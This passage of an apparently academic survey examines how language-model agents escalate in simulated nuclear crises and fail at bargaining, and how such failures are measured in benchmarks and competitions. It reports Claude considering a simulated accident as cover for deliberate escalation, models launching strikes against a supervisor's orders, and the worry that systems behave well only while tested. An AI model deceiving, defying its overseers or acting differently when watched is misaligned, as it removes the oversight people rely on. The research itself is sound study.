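In 95% of the games, at least one side crossed the threshold that Payne labels tactical nuclear use. The actual rate of use may be lower, because the count includes two threats of strategic attack that the scale ranks above a limited strike. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* describes the 95% as threats, while Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) describes it as use. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lower level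 and a simulated accident escalated it to all-out war.

After a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Payne suggests that training may make it harder for models to give in than to escalate, or that they may see any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

The scoring offers a simpler explanation. Each turn, the side that escalates further takes territory from the other in proportion to the difference in escalation, and a large enough lead wins the game. No rule turns a ceasefire proposal into an agreement, so a side that concedes while its opponent fights only loses ground. For players that care only about winning, there is no bargaining range. A player that also cared about casualties might prefer a settlement, but Payne notes that the code does not make the players' goals explicit.

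The scenarios add further pressure. One awards an entire mining concession to whoever holds more territory at the deadline. In another, each side reads that success requires "decisive nuclear action". Two describe a rising and a declining power, but the rules do not make the rising power stronger over time, so these scenarios test how models respond to talk of decline without the shift in power that creates a commitment problem.

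GPT-5.2 lost all its open-ended games against other models but won 75% of its games with a deadline. Payne thinks its training made it restrained except when defeat is certain. The deadlines came with different stories, so he acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effects of deadline and story, but he considers time pressure the better explanation. Running each story with and without a deadline would test this.

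The accidents are the part of the design most relevant to private information. A nuclear-level action has a 5–15% chance of becoming more severe than the model intended, and only the model that chose the action learns that this was an accident. A deliberate attacker would also have reason to claim an accident, so the other side should not believe a plain denial. Claude considered using one of its accidents as cover for a deliberate escalation. A version in which both sides learn about accidents would show how much of the escalation comes from hiding them, but Payne did not run one.

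### Comparing old and new models

The best-known earlier study is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). In each simulation, a single model controlled eight fictional nations for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade agreements to nuclear strikes. The researchers scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation and ran ten simulations for each model and scenario.

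All five models showed some escalation at the start, even in a scenario with no initial conflict. In that scenario, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from 10 to 26. Nuclear strikes made up 0.2% of its actions and 7% of those taken by a version of GPT-4 without safety training. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 launched no nuclear strikes.

Newer models have not clearly become more peaceful. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that in 2025 Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 later models, including nuclear strikes that violated a supervisor's orders. Payne's 95% does not show that models have become more aggressive either, because he counted games in which either side ever crossed a threshold, while Rivera and colleagues counted the share of all actions. His rules also reward the side that escalates further.

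The earlier study also gives no payoffs for the final outcomes, so it cannot show whether a war left every nation worse off than some available deal would have. It does not isolate a cause of the escalation it reports, and its score counts arming as escalation even if the weapons deter an attack.

### A peace worth refusing

Some newer games include offers. In *Age of LLM* (Ricci 2026), two models compete to destroy each other's base while secretly gathering uranium for a bomb. They can exchange messages, propose a ceasefire or peace, or demand surrender. Of 54 matches among 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, only one ended in an agreed peace.

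That was not necessarily a failure to bargain. A win scores 3, peace scores 1 for each side, and mutual destruction scores 0. If two players are evenly matched and one is sure to win, fighting is worth an average of 1.5 points to each, so both should refuse peace. Both would prefer peace only if the risk of mutual destruction were above one in three. The prompt also presented peace only as a way to force a draw.

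If peace scored 2 for each side, evenly matched players would gain from it. A player whose secret stockpile gave it more than a two-thirds chance of winning would still refuse peace, and a weaker player would have reason to pretend to have such a stockpile. The game would then contain the private-information problem from the first section.

The existing rules come closer to that problem when a player demands surrender. A player that gives in scores 0.5 instead of zero, while its opponent gets the full 3 points. Surrender is therefore better for a player whose chance of winning is below one in six. The player can't see its opponent's uranium, so it has to judge whether the demand is a bluff. Ricci does not vary what the players know, so the matches cannot show how much the secrecy matters.

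### Theory that the models have read

A language model may attack in a simulated crisis because its training text, which includes many discussions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Cold War, presents attacking as the rational choice in such games. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, add that the literature on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve far more than ending a war or accepting defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on it. Rivera and colleagues had earlier suggested a similar bias but did not test it.

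Payne replies that a recognisable setting lets models use relevant knowledge, and that different models behaved very differently in the same setting. Those differences show that the Cold War framing did not determine a single result, but each model could still have been following a different pattern from its training.

Testing models on events that happened after their training removes one source of recall. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) did this with the early stages of a conflict in the Middle East, giving models only the information available at each moment. But the models judged how events would unfold and did not bargain. For a game, a better test is to choose payoffs for which the familiar argument, that backward induction always requires an immediate attack, is wrong. A model that makes this argument in the version with 4, 3, 2 and 1 points is reciting it without checking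 it.

### The effect of wording

*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models on a dispute over Greenland and found that framing it in terms of coercion raised the escalation rate from 10.7% to 28.6%. According to *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English, the only language used in Payne's simulations.

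Chupilkin answers that nobody can sample from all possible prompts, and that a small change in wording may create a different game. He therefore looks for results that hold across models, and his main comparisons hold when he leaves out any one of the four. But this check does not test whether the results depend on the wording. Each of his treatments is itself a change in the prompt, so a model may be responding to a phrase instead of the incentive it describes, as the fall in first-period wars suggests.

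*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) uses a better check. It repeats runs, randomizes the order of answers and adds framing sentences to otherwise identical scenarios. Chupilkin's experiment could use several paraphrases of each prompt. A treatment effect would be convincing if it were larger than the differences in results between paraphrases.

### Players with nothing to lose

Panda and Reddie argue that war games between language models provide evidence about the models, not about human conflict. Chupilkin also says his agents cannot replace human subjects. Payne is more optimistic about using models to explore human crises, provided researchers first establish where model and human reasoning differ. He suggests that models may use nuclear weapons readily because they lack the fear that restrained leaders in 1962.

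The lack of stakes is a problem even for researchers interested only in AI. Quek could pay his human subjects according to their results, but a prompted model receives nothing for reaching the outcome described as best in its prompt, and it may not prefer the outcomes in the stated order. Payne thinks GPT-5.2 sometimes put avoiding escalation ahead of winning. If so, some of its defeats were not failures by its own standard. A simple control would be to let one agent choose the final outcome alone, before it meets an opponent, to check that it follows the ranking.

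These models also do not learn from the wars they lose. Twenty games played by GPT-5 sample the behaviour of one model, so they cannot show the range of habits that twenty separately trained agents could develop. Prompting is still a realistic way to study systems that people will use by prompting them, and Rivera and colleagues expect military users to supply goals and historical context in much the same way. But the results reflect a model's general training and do not show how it would behave if it had learned from the game's incentives.

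An experimenter could compare the two by adding numerical payoffs to Chupilkin's game and training copies of a small model on each of the four versions. If the untrained model fought early in the ten-period game but the trained copies learned not to fight before the last period, the early wars would have come from tendencies the model had before training rather than from the lack of a peaceful equilibrium.

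## Measuring the cost of failed bargaining

Studies of simulated crises mostly count wars. Counting gives every failure the same weight and leaves out the value agents lose in poor deals. Other measures correct for these problems, but they can rank the same agents differently.

Suppose two groups of agents each have 100 encounters, and the best deal in each encounter is worth 10 to the two parties combined. Group A reaches 90 deals worth 9 each and fails to agree in the other 10 encounters, which leaves both sides with nothing. Group B reaches 98 deals worth the full 10, but its other two encounters end in fights worth −60 each.

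| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters without a deal | 10% | 2% |
| Average value per encounter | 8.1 | 8.6 |
| Total deadweight loss | 190 | 140 |
| Loss in the worst encounter | 10 | 70 |
| Share of the total loss from the two worst encounters | 11% | 100% |

Group B has a better agreement rate and average value, but all of its loss comes from two disasters. Group A is the better choice for anyone who could not survive a loss of 70.

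Group B's lead is also fragile, because a third fight would raise its loss to 210. If its agents fight in 2% of encounters on average, about a third of samples of 100 encounters will contain three or more fights.

A tail measure makes such disasters visible. If *L*<sub>(1)</sub> is the largest loss, *L*<sub>(2)</sub> the next largest and so on, the average loss in the worst *k* encounters is

(*L*<sub>(1)</sub> + *L*<sub>(2)</sub> + … + *L*<sub>(*k*)</sub>) / *k*

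The average over the worst two encounters is 10 in Group A and 70 in Group B. Over the worst ten it is 10 and 14, so the gap between the groups depends on *k*. The measure also needs a lot of data. An agent that starts a ruinous fight in 3% of encounters has a 54% chance of starting none in 20 games, the number Chupilkin ran for each model and version.

### Counting deals and adding up value

The disagreement rate is

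encounters without a deal / encounters in which some deal would benefit both parties

The denominator matters because some negotiations should end without a deal. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* reports 15,000 price negotiations among five models. In a third of them, the buyer's limit was below the seller's, so any sale would have hurt at least one side. The study therefore adds a violation rate, the share of negotiations in which an agent accepts a price beyond its own limit. When no worthwhile sale was possible, sellers' violation rates ranged from zero for OpenAI's o3 to 2.3% for GPT-4.1.

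If the price is *p*, the buyer's limit *b* and the seller's limit *s*, the buyer's share of the gains is (*b* − *p*)/(*b* − *s*). The study calculates this share only for deals that respect both limits, so it leaves out failed negotiations. Training two smaller models on examples of negotiation roughly doubled their share but reduced the number of deals. Reinforcement learning then restored many of the deals but lowered the share somewhat. Averaging an agent's gains over all negotiations, with each failure counted as zero, accounts for both the share and the number of deals.

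Deadweight loss puts a size on each failure and includes the value lost in poor deals. If *W*<sub>i</sub> is what the parties receive together in encounter *i* and *W*<sub>i</sub>* is the most they could have received, the total loss is

Σ (*W*<sub>i</sub>* − *W*<sub>i</sub>)

Adding up the parties' payoffs ignores who gets what, so a split of 10 and 0 scores the same as one of 5 and 5. Adding is also reasonable for money but arbitrary for two agents' reward points.

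### Choosing the baseline

The formula doesn't specify what the parties "could have received". This could mean the full surplus, which is everything they could share if they knew each other's private information, or the most that any mechanism could achieve while that information stays hidden. In the buyer-and-seller example with hidden, evenly spread values, the best mechanism captures only about 84% of the full surplus. Agents that capture 80% therefore fall 20 percentage points short of the full surplus but only about 4 points short of what is achievable.

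The right comparison is thus

avoidable loss = average value under the best achievable mechanism − average value the agents received

This applies to averages over all the possible hidden values. It can't tell an experimenter whether one particular missed sale was avoidable.

An experimenter who wants to judge agents under fixed rules can instead compare them with the equilibrium of the game they played. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, did this for a supply contract in which only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. Nine language models negotiated against copies of themselves for up to ten rounds, and each round of delay reduced the value of a deal. The table gives results as percentages of the full surplus without delay.

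| | Average rounds | Value captured, ignoring delay | Value captured, counting delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest model from each company | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% |
| Middle models | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% |
| Weakest models | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% |
| Equilibrium | 1.25 | 100.0% | 96.4% |

The models agreed in 98.9% of negotiations, so a count of failures would have shown almost no problem. But once delay is counted, they lost about a third of the surplus, and the equilibrium explains less than 4 percentage points of that loss. An agreement rate would also hide the strongest models' advantage, because the weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, and these would count as successes.

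The delay cost depends on discount factors that Liang and Xu wrote into the prompts. Since a round between language models takes seconds, they describe the discounted figures as a stress test rather than an estimate of real losses.

### Distance from the best deals

Researchers on automated negotiation often measure how far an outcome lies from the Pareto frontier, the set of all Pareto-optimal outcomes. *Automated Configuration of Negotiation Strategies* (2020) uses the straight-line distance to the nearest point on it:

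min<sub>*f*</sub> √[(*u*<sub>A</sub>(*o*) − *u*<sub>A</sub>(*f*))² + (*u*<sub>B</sub>(*o*) − *u*<sub>B</sub>(*f*))²]

where *o* is the outcome, *f* is any outcome on the frontier, and *u*<sub>A</sub> and *u*<sub>B</sub> are the parties' payoffs. The measure does not require a welfare function, but it can miss a loss in the total. When A lied in the worked Deal or No Deal example, the players ended up on the frontier with one point less between them. If the parties are dividing a fixed sum, every agreement is on the frontier, however lopsided.

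Whether the average includes failed sessions matters even more. *Deep Learnable Strategy Templates for Multi-Issue Bilateral Negotiation* (2022) averages the distance from the frontier over agreements only. The 2020 study seems to include failures, judging by its results for an agent named Hardliner. Hardliner reached a deal in 49.6% of sessions and averaged 0.496 points, so it must have received about 1 point, the maximum, in each deal. Such deals lie on or near the frontier. Hardliner's average distance of 0.507 must therefore come almost entirely from failed sessions, and an average over agreements only would have made the agent look almost perfectly efficient.

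### Unfamiliar partners

To compare self-play with cross-play, suppose a researcher trains *S* pairs of agents separately, and *J*(*i*, *j*) is the score when the first agent from pair *i* meets the second agent from pair *j*. The average scores are

self-play = (1/*S*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *J*(*i*, *i*)

cross-play = [1/(*S*(*S* − 1))] Σ<sub>*i*≠*j*</sub> *J*(*i*, *j*)

and the gap is the first minus the second. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, used this cross-play average for agents that share a single reward. Bargainers have separate rewards, so *J* has to be a welfare function or something like the normalised score that Stastny and colleagues used for the concert game.

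A small gap between how well agents do with familiar partners and with strangers may only mean that they do equally badly with both. A large gap does not prove that the agents have clashing habits. In *OvercookedV2* (2025), which studies agents cooking together, some pairs of strangers failed completely. Training the agents from more varied starting positions nearly closed the gap, which suggests that playing with strangers had led to situations the agents had never practised.

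Hu and colleagues also report a cross-play average that excludes the worst model. Excluding it helps when judging a training method if one run has gone wrong, but in a bargaining test it could remove the worst failures, which the experimenter most needs to see.

Most researchers vary only the random seed, the number that sets a training run's chance events. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether that is enough. They trained 22 versions of one method with different programming details, eight times each, and kept the 11 that did well in self-play. Agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from another.

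That supports the usual practice for one cooperative game in which everyone has agreed on the training method. A company whose negotiator will meet one trained on a different idea of fairness could not rely on the same evidence, because the tit-for-tat agents in the concert game failed only when their ideas of fairness differed.

### Opponents that adapt

To measure exploitability, a researcher freezes an agent and trains an opponent against it. If A's policy is π<sub>A</sub> and B's original policy is π<sub>B</sub>, A's exploitability is

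max<sub>π′</sub> *u*<sub>B</sub>(π<sub>A</sub>, π′) − *u*<sub>B</sub>(π<sub>A</sub>, π<sub>B</sub>)

where π′ can be any policy for B. *OpenSpiel* (2019), a software library for games, adds up the equivalent gain for every player. The total is zero in a Nash equilibrium.

Training may not find the best reply, so the result is a lower bound on exploitability. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) trained neural networks that found 86–97% of the true value in two small games where it could be calculated. They also suggest recording how much training the opponent needs, because a strong chess program with one obscure weakness and a program that always resigns can have the same exploitability.

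Timbers and colleagues studied zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In bargaining, an opponent may gain by learning to avoid a fight, which also helps the frozen agent. An agent that refuses every deal would get a perfect exploitability score, since no opponent can gain anything from it. The researcher should therefore also report the agent's own payoff against the trained opponent.

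There is a trade-off between low exploitability and frequent agreement, as there was in the concert game. Suppose an agent is dividing 10 points with partners that demand 5, 6, 7 or 8, each a quarter of the time, and the agent accepts any demand up to a fixed limit.

| Largest demand it accepts | Encounters that end in a deal | Agent's average payoff with these partners | Agent's payoff after an opponent adapts |
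|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 1.25 | 5 |
| 6 | 50% | 2.25 | 4 |
| 7 | 75% | 3.00 | 3 |
| 8 | 100% | 3.50 | 2 |

The most flexible agent does best when its partners never change. An opponent that learns how far the agent will concede will demand exactly that much, which reverses the ranking. Real concessions don't always lead to agreement. In the tournament of price negotiations, buyers that conceded quickly had both the lowest share of the gains and the lowest deal rate.

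A stubborn agent can score well when its partners give way. Hardliner scored 0.496, below the 0.577 of an agent named Conceder. But Hardliner received about 1 point per deal, so it would have beaten that score if 58% of its sessions had ended in agreement. The choice of partners can therefore decide which agent scores higher.

### What competitions reward

The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) has run since 2010. Teams submit programs that negotiate in round-robin tournaments, usually over several issues and without knowing each other's preferences. According to *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025), the competition's measures have included an agent's average payoff, the sum of both agents' payoffs, and the distance from a fair solution such as Nash's. *ChargingBoul* (2025), which describes a 2022 entry, lists the sum of payoffs as one of that year's two main measures.

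*The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 negotiation league evaluated agents by individual payoff and distance from the Nash solution, while a supply-chain league ranked them by profit alone. One of three agents that tied for first place in a supply-chain track shared gains almost equally in order to agree quickly, so scoring by profit did not simply favour toughness. Factories in that track negotiate day after day, so an agent's behaviour can affect how its partners treat it later.

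The 2026 negotiation league rewarded agents for misleading each other. Under the rules in ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2026* (2026), agent A's score was

(*u*<sub>A</sub>(*o*) − *r*<sub>A</sub>) / (max *u*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>A</sub>) + τ<sub>A</sub> / (τ<sub>A</sub> + τ<sub>B</sub>)

where *r*<sub>A</sub> is A's payoff without a deal and τ<sub>A</sub>, between 0 and 1, measures how accurately A guessed the order of B's preferences. An agent therefore gained by guessing well and by making its opponent guess badly.

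Suppose a deal gives A 0.6 and B 0.3 on the first part of the score, while τ<sub>A</sub> is 0.8 and τ<sub>B</sub> is 0.4. A then scores 1.27 and B 0.63. The rules appear to award the second part even without a deal. If so, A would still get 0.67 and B 0.33 when bargaining fails, just over half of what each scores with the deal. Because the formula has no term for joint value, it encourages the concealment that makes bargaining fail and also reduces the penalty for failure.

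Average scores in these tournaments can also hide an agent's worst results. *Tournament 18922 Results* (2026) covers a practice round in May with five agents. A "Boulware" agent, which holds out until close to the deadline, won with an average of 5,075 points but scored zero in at least a quarter of its negotiations. The second-placed agent averaged 4,862 and never scored below 446. Ranking the agents by the lowest quarter of their results would have put it well ahead of the winner.

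ANAC's *HAN* (2026), a league in which agents negotiate with people, named separate winners for individual advantage and for subjective evaluation. The GLEE Competition (2026), held in August, used a rating to rank agents in bargaining, negotiation and persuasion. If every agent in such a competition became more stubborn, many more deals could fail without changing the ranking.

### Measuring dispositions

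Ruinous fights may be too rare to appear in a test. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2024 measurement agenda, Taylor therefore proposes looking for properties that would make an AI system more likely to start or escalate one. The Center worries most that advanced systems in conflict might deliberately cause suffering on a vast scale.

Taylor defines spite as a preference for frustrating what other agents want, and vengefulness as spite towards those the system believes have wronged it. The list also includes tendencies to make large threats, escalate conflicts and punish wrongdoers disproportionately. Tolerance for risk is on the list because fighting usually makes outcomes more variable. Some missing abilities also matter, such as the ability to find a deal that benefits both sides.

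One possible measure of spite is the weight α that an agent puts on making an opponent lose, as the sanctioning agents in Diplomacy do. If an agent gives up *x* points solely to make another party lose *y* points, it acts as though α were at least *x*/*y*. Giving up 2 points to make the other party lose 5 implies an α of at least 0.4.

The word "solely" is hard to test because an agent may also punish to deter future harm. Taylor stresses that a measurement has to separate excessive punishment from deterrence and the enforcement of norms. An experimenter could let the agent harm an anonymous party that it will never meet again, in a setting where nobody else will find out. If the agent accepts a loss to harm the party only after that party has cheated it, the agent is vengeful rather than generally spiteful.

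Taylor proposes checking whether different tests of the same property agree, whether small changes in wording alter the results, and which test best predicts behaviour in new settings. Researchers could then study how prompts, rewards and training data affect the property. In one project on the agenda, Maxime Riché trains models to be spiteful in simple games based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and tests whether the spite carries over to other situations.

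It is unknown whether any of this would transfer to a high-stakes conflict. Researchers cannot simulate one realistically enough to check their predictions, and Taylor acknowledges that they may never be able to. The proposed substitute is to test how well a measurement predicts behaviour across the situations researchers can create. That is weaker evidence, because an advanced system might behave well only while it is being tested. Developers could also use the measurements to train spite out of their models, but Taylor warns that this would make the measurements far less useful.

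The Center was "fairly uncertain" whether work on current models would produce methods that transfer to more advanced ones. It expected more of the value to come from researchers learning how to define and measure such properties.

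## Why these testbeds are fewer than commons benchmarks

Researchers can look for spite or wasted value in any game that gives agents something to fight over, but many take their games from existing collections. The best-known collections have plenty of games about free-riding and overused resources and hardly any built around private information, binding commitments or threats.

### Counting the games in Melting Pot

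Melting Pot is a large collection of simulated worlds for reinforcement learners, developed mainly at DeepMind. Agents train in a world, called a substrate, and are then tested in scenarios set in that world, usually alongside bots they did not encounter in training. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) presented the original 21 substrates. The second version, described in *Melting Pot 2.0*, has over 250 scenarios. Its developers report over 50 substrates, but the paper's contents list only 49.

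The table sorts those 49 by the main obstacle the rules create to a good joint result, with a separate row for open competition. The second column counts each version of a game separately, and the third counts all versions as one.

| Main obstacle | Substrates | Distinct games | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temptation to free-ride, overuse a resource or otherwise defect | 11 | 8 | Clean Up, Commons Harvest, Prisoner's Dilemma |
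| Difficulty of working together | 19 | 7 | Collaborative Cooking, Stag Hunt |
| Open competition | 10 | 4 | Paintball, Predator-Prey |
| Disagreement over who gets what | 8 | 4 | Territory, Chicken, Bach or Stravinsky, Fruit Market |
| One player's ignorance of what the other needs | 1 | 1 | Daycare |

Some of these choices are debatable. If Territory is mainly about the temptation to invade a neighbour, its three versions belong in the first row, and the count becomes 14 to 5 instead of 11 to 8. Melting Pot has its own chart of the concepts in each substrate, but it is meant only as a rough guide.

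Games about who gets what are therefore not rare, but none of the 49 is built around a secret that a player would benefit from misrepresenting when bargaining, a move that commits a player irrevocably to a demand, or an action for making a threat.

Several existing environments come close to testing how private information can make bargaining fail. In Daycare, a child knows which fruit it can eat and its parent does not, but the child gains by revealing this. The impostor in Hidden Agenda has reason to lie, but one team's gain is the other's loss, so there is no mutually beneficial deal for them to miss. Fruit Market does contain a bargaining problem, since apple farmers and banana farmers can offer to swap, say, one apple for two bananas, and each can fall back on growing its own food. If the farmers differed in their skill at growing the fruit they like to eat, and these skills were secret,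 those with a poor fallback would have reason to pretend to have a good one.

Chicken includes something like commitment. Players walk around collecting "hawk" and "dove" items, and when two meet, each one's mix of items determines how aggressively it plays. Neither can see what the other is carrying. Each starts with one item of each kind, so a player that collects five hawk items plays hawk with weight 6/7. If both do this, they get about 0.9 points each, compared with about 3.1 if both had collected five dove items. A player can still change course by collecting the other kind, so the choice is not binding, though undoing it takes effort.

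Territory comes closest to war. Players earn points from walls painted in their own colour, and two hits from a player's beam permanently destroy a wall or remove another player from the game. As with Fearon's gunslingers, the victim of a successful first strike cannot retaliate. Each wall yields an average of 0.01 points per step, so destroying one with 800 steps left wastes about 8 points if a player would otherwise have held it. An experimenter could test for a commitment problem by adding a border treaty that the program enforces and comparing how many walls survive with and without it.

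### A definition that leaves bargaining out

Much of the work on temptation to defect uses sequential social dilemmas, which Joel Leibo and others introduced in 2017. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) describes these games as simple social dilemmas extended over space and time, so that selfish actions bring immediate rewards while their effects on the group appear later.

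*SocialJax* (2025), a suite of these games, compares two averages. *R*<sub>c</sub>(*l* + 1) is the reward of a player who cooperates when *l* others also do, and *R*<sub>d</sub>(*l*) is the reward of a player who defects in the same situation. Suppose each of four players can pay 1 to create a benefit of 2, which all four share equally. Then

*R*<sub>c</sub>(*l* + 1) = (*l* + 1)/2 − 1 and *R*<sub>d</sub>(*l*) = *l*/2

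A player always gets 0.5 more by defecting than by contributing, yet each player gets 1 if all four contribute and 0 if none do.

To draw this comparison, a designer first has to label each player's behaviour as cooperation or defection. That is easy when the choice is whether to clean a river, but much harder in the lopsided concert game, where each agent could call its own choice cooperative. Researchers trying to build sequential social dilemmas are therefore unlikely to produce a bargaining game.

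The original categories, public goods and common resources, are still in use. *SocialJax* covers both, and *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* divides sequential social dilemmas into these two kinds. The three scenarios in GovSim, a 2024 benchmark for language models, are all commons problems: a shared lake, a common pasture and industrial pollution. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that the best of the 15 models tested on GovSim kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases.

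### How well the explanations hold up

Early environments influenced later benchmarks. Melting Pot took Coins from Lerer and Peysakhovich and Clean Up from a 2018 paper. Commons Harvest uses a mechanism from 2010 that other researchers adapted for learning agents in 2017. Melting Pot's developers also say that economic accounts of natural resource management and public goods inspired some of the scenarios. Reusing a game saves a lot of work. Leibo and colleagues compare building a single test environment to creating a new computer game. These early games may have crowded out bargaining, but that is only an inference. The effort of building environments cannot be the whole explanation, because the game in which two players may each commit to demanding 7 out of 10 needs only a table with four cells.

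Two design decisions also made bargaining difficult to include in the first Melting Pot. It left out communication and turn-based games, although its designers saw no reason why later versions could not include communication. It also fully supported only symmetric games, in which all players have the same kinds of observations and actions. Such games suit a shared orchard better than a sale, where the buyer and seller have different roles. The second version added separate roles, and Fruit Market added formal offers, so these limits do not explain why hidden values and binding demands are still missing.

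A commons game is also easier to score. Melting Pot's main measure is the average reward of the agents under test. For one version of Commons Harvest, the developers acknowledge that this measure ignores how rewards are distributed, but it is still a reasonable guide to whether agents have preserved the orchard. In the lopsided concert game, two agents under test would average 2.5 at Bach and 2 at Stravinsky, so the score would favour the agent that wants the largest total over the one that wants equality. This dispute doesn't arise in Melting Pot's own Bach or Stravinsky, where the payoffs are 3 and 2 for one concert and 2 and 3 for the other.

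In an overview of its research, the Center on Long-Term Risk similarly observes that the sequential social dilemmas studied so far have a single compelling cooperative outcome, unlike many real disputes. No designer seems to have given this difference as a reason for choosing one kind of game over the other, but a benchmark has to rank agents, and that is simpler when everyone accepts the score.

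Joint training can hide bargaining failures, as the results for LOLA showed. Melting Pot provides further evidence from agents that Leibo and colleagues trained to maximise the group's average reward instead of their own. In Bach or Stravinsky and Stag Hunt, two types of these prosocial agents did about as well in training as their selfish counterparts, but their scores fell closer to those of random play when they met unfamiliar bots. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to the agents having learned only to cooperate in training, which left them open to exploitation.

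This may explain why researchers were slow to notice bargaining failures, but it does not explain the gaps in Melting Pot, which is designed to test agents with unfamiliar partners. Most of those partners behave in fixed ways, as in the repeated Bach or Stravinsky, so an agent never has to reach an agreement with another learner whose strategy relies on the agent adapting.

Threats and hidden facts may also be unattractive because they are hard to learn about. A successful threat never has to be carried out, so the learner gets little experience of what follows a refusal. If one player makes a threat in 5% of episodes and the other refuses 1% of threats, only one episode in 2,000 contains a refusal. Hidden facts also divide the learner's experience among many cases. If each of two players has one of five equally likely costs of fighting, each combination occurs in only one game in 25.

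This explanation is an inference, and the difficulty seems manageable. Agents in Melting Pot trained for a billion steps, or about a million episodes of 1,000 steps, which would include around 500 refusals at the rates above. Designers can also build the rare behaviour into a bot. In two of the Coins scenarios, the partner punishes an agent for taking the wrong coins by going first for the coins that hurt the agent most, even when this reduces its own reward. Any agent that takes the wrong coins therefore soon encounters punishment.

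Disagreement over theory is a less convincing explanation. Bargaining games often have many equilibria, and Hammond and colleagues note that researchers dispute whether one can always identify the right one. A designer might therefore hesitate to build a game with no agreed correct answer. But repeated social dilemmas also have many equilibria, and researchers still build testbeds from them. Some bargaining models, including the one Tingley tested, also make precise predictions.

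Some evidence suggests that builders are willing to train agents that threaten, and there is no clear evidence that they are reluctant. Melting Pot's developers deliberately produced aggressive bots for the Territory scenarios by training them alongside bots that earned extra reward for attacking. The Center on Long-Term Risk's measurement agenda includes a project that trains language models to be spiteful. A company might be more cautious about releasing such an agent, but a small agent that can only fire a beam in a grid world poses little danger.

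A simpler possibility is that researchers were still working on social dilemmas. In the 2022 tests, none of the standard learning methods cooperated in Coins, and only prosocial agents did significantly better than random play in Clean Up. Hammond and colleagues add that most research on groups of agents had until recently dealt with pure cooperation or pure competition, and that even the safety of single systems remained unsolved. The Center on Long-Term Risk also blames a shortage of people in AI safety with the relevant expertise, which it attributes partly to the many fields the work draws on. These are informed opinions about why the whole area received little attention, and they apply more to bargaining than to commons games only because research on bargaining started later.

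### Decades of negotiation games

A researcher in automated negotiation could reasonably dispute that bargaining testbeds are fewer than commons benchmarks. Benac and colleagues describe the tasks of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition as a widely used benchmark for two-party negotiation under private preferences. Bargaining would seem to have plenty of testbeds if we counted those tasks, the many versions of Deal or No Deal and the recent price-haggling games for language models. Melting Pot is a poor source of such games because its designers initially left out messages and turns.

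General collections now also include bargaining. *Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) uses MultiAgentBench, a set of tasks for language models that includes bargaining between buyers and sellers, who can make offers, walk away or switch partners. Agents also write code together and play a social deduction game. The benchmark scores them on task success and how well they coordinate. These scores can show that a sale failed, but not whether the cause was a hidden price limit, a stubborn demand or a misunderstanding.

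Other researchers use bargaining to test algorithms. *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests whether an algorithm can find approximate equilibria from a limited record of past play. In its bargaining game, two players split a pool of items with private values, much as in Deal or No Deal. Each round of delay reduces a deal's value by only 1%, so a deal after nine rounds keeps 91% of its value. For this test, researchers can treat a breakdown as just a low payoff, without knowing what caused it.

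The shortage is therefore narrower than the count suggests. It is mainly a shortage of tests that produce breakdown and then identify its cause, and parts of such tests already exist. GLEE lets an experimenter reveal the players' values, and Kramár and colleagues compared binding with breakable agreements in Diplomacy. Zhu and colleagues built a game around joint commitments and cite Powell's work on war. There seems to be no shared suite in which the same agents can play with each of these conditions switched on or off.

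Benac and colleagues found strong tests for negotiations over a single final deal, but not for several parties making binding commitments one after another, so they built a benchmark for that. They also note that research on coalition formation has a rich theory but, to their knowledge, no dominant set of tests. Their benchmark covers binding promises but leaves out hidden preferences, so the two are still largely tested separately.

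### What researchers have asked for, and what funders have supported

The most comprehensive recent agenda is a report by Hammond and colleagues, which the Cooperative AI Foundation published in February 2025. They divide the failures of groups of AI systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. They define conflict as any outcome among agents with partly opposed goals that is not Pareto-optimal, so it covers both a depleted fishery and a war. They also list seven risk factors, including unequal information and problems of commitment and trust. Their discussion of commitment includes threats and mistaken commitments.

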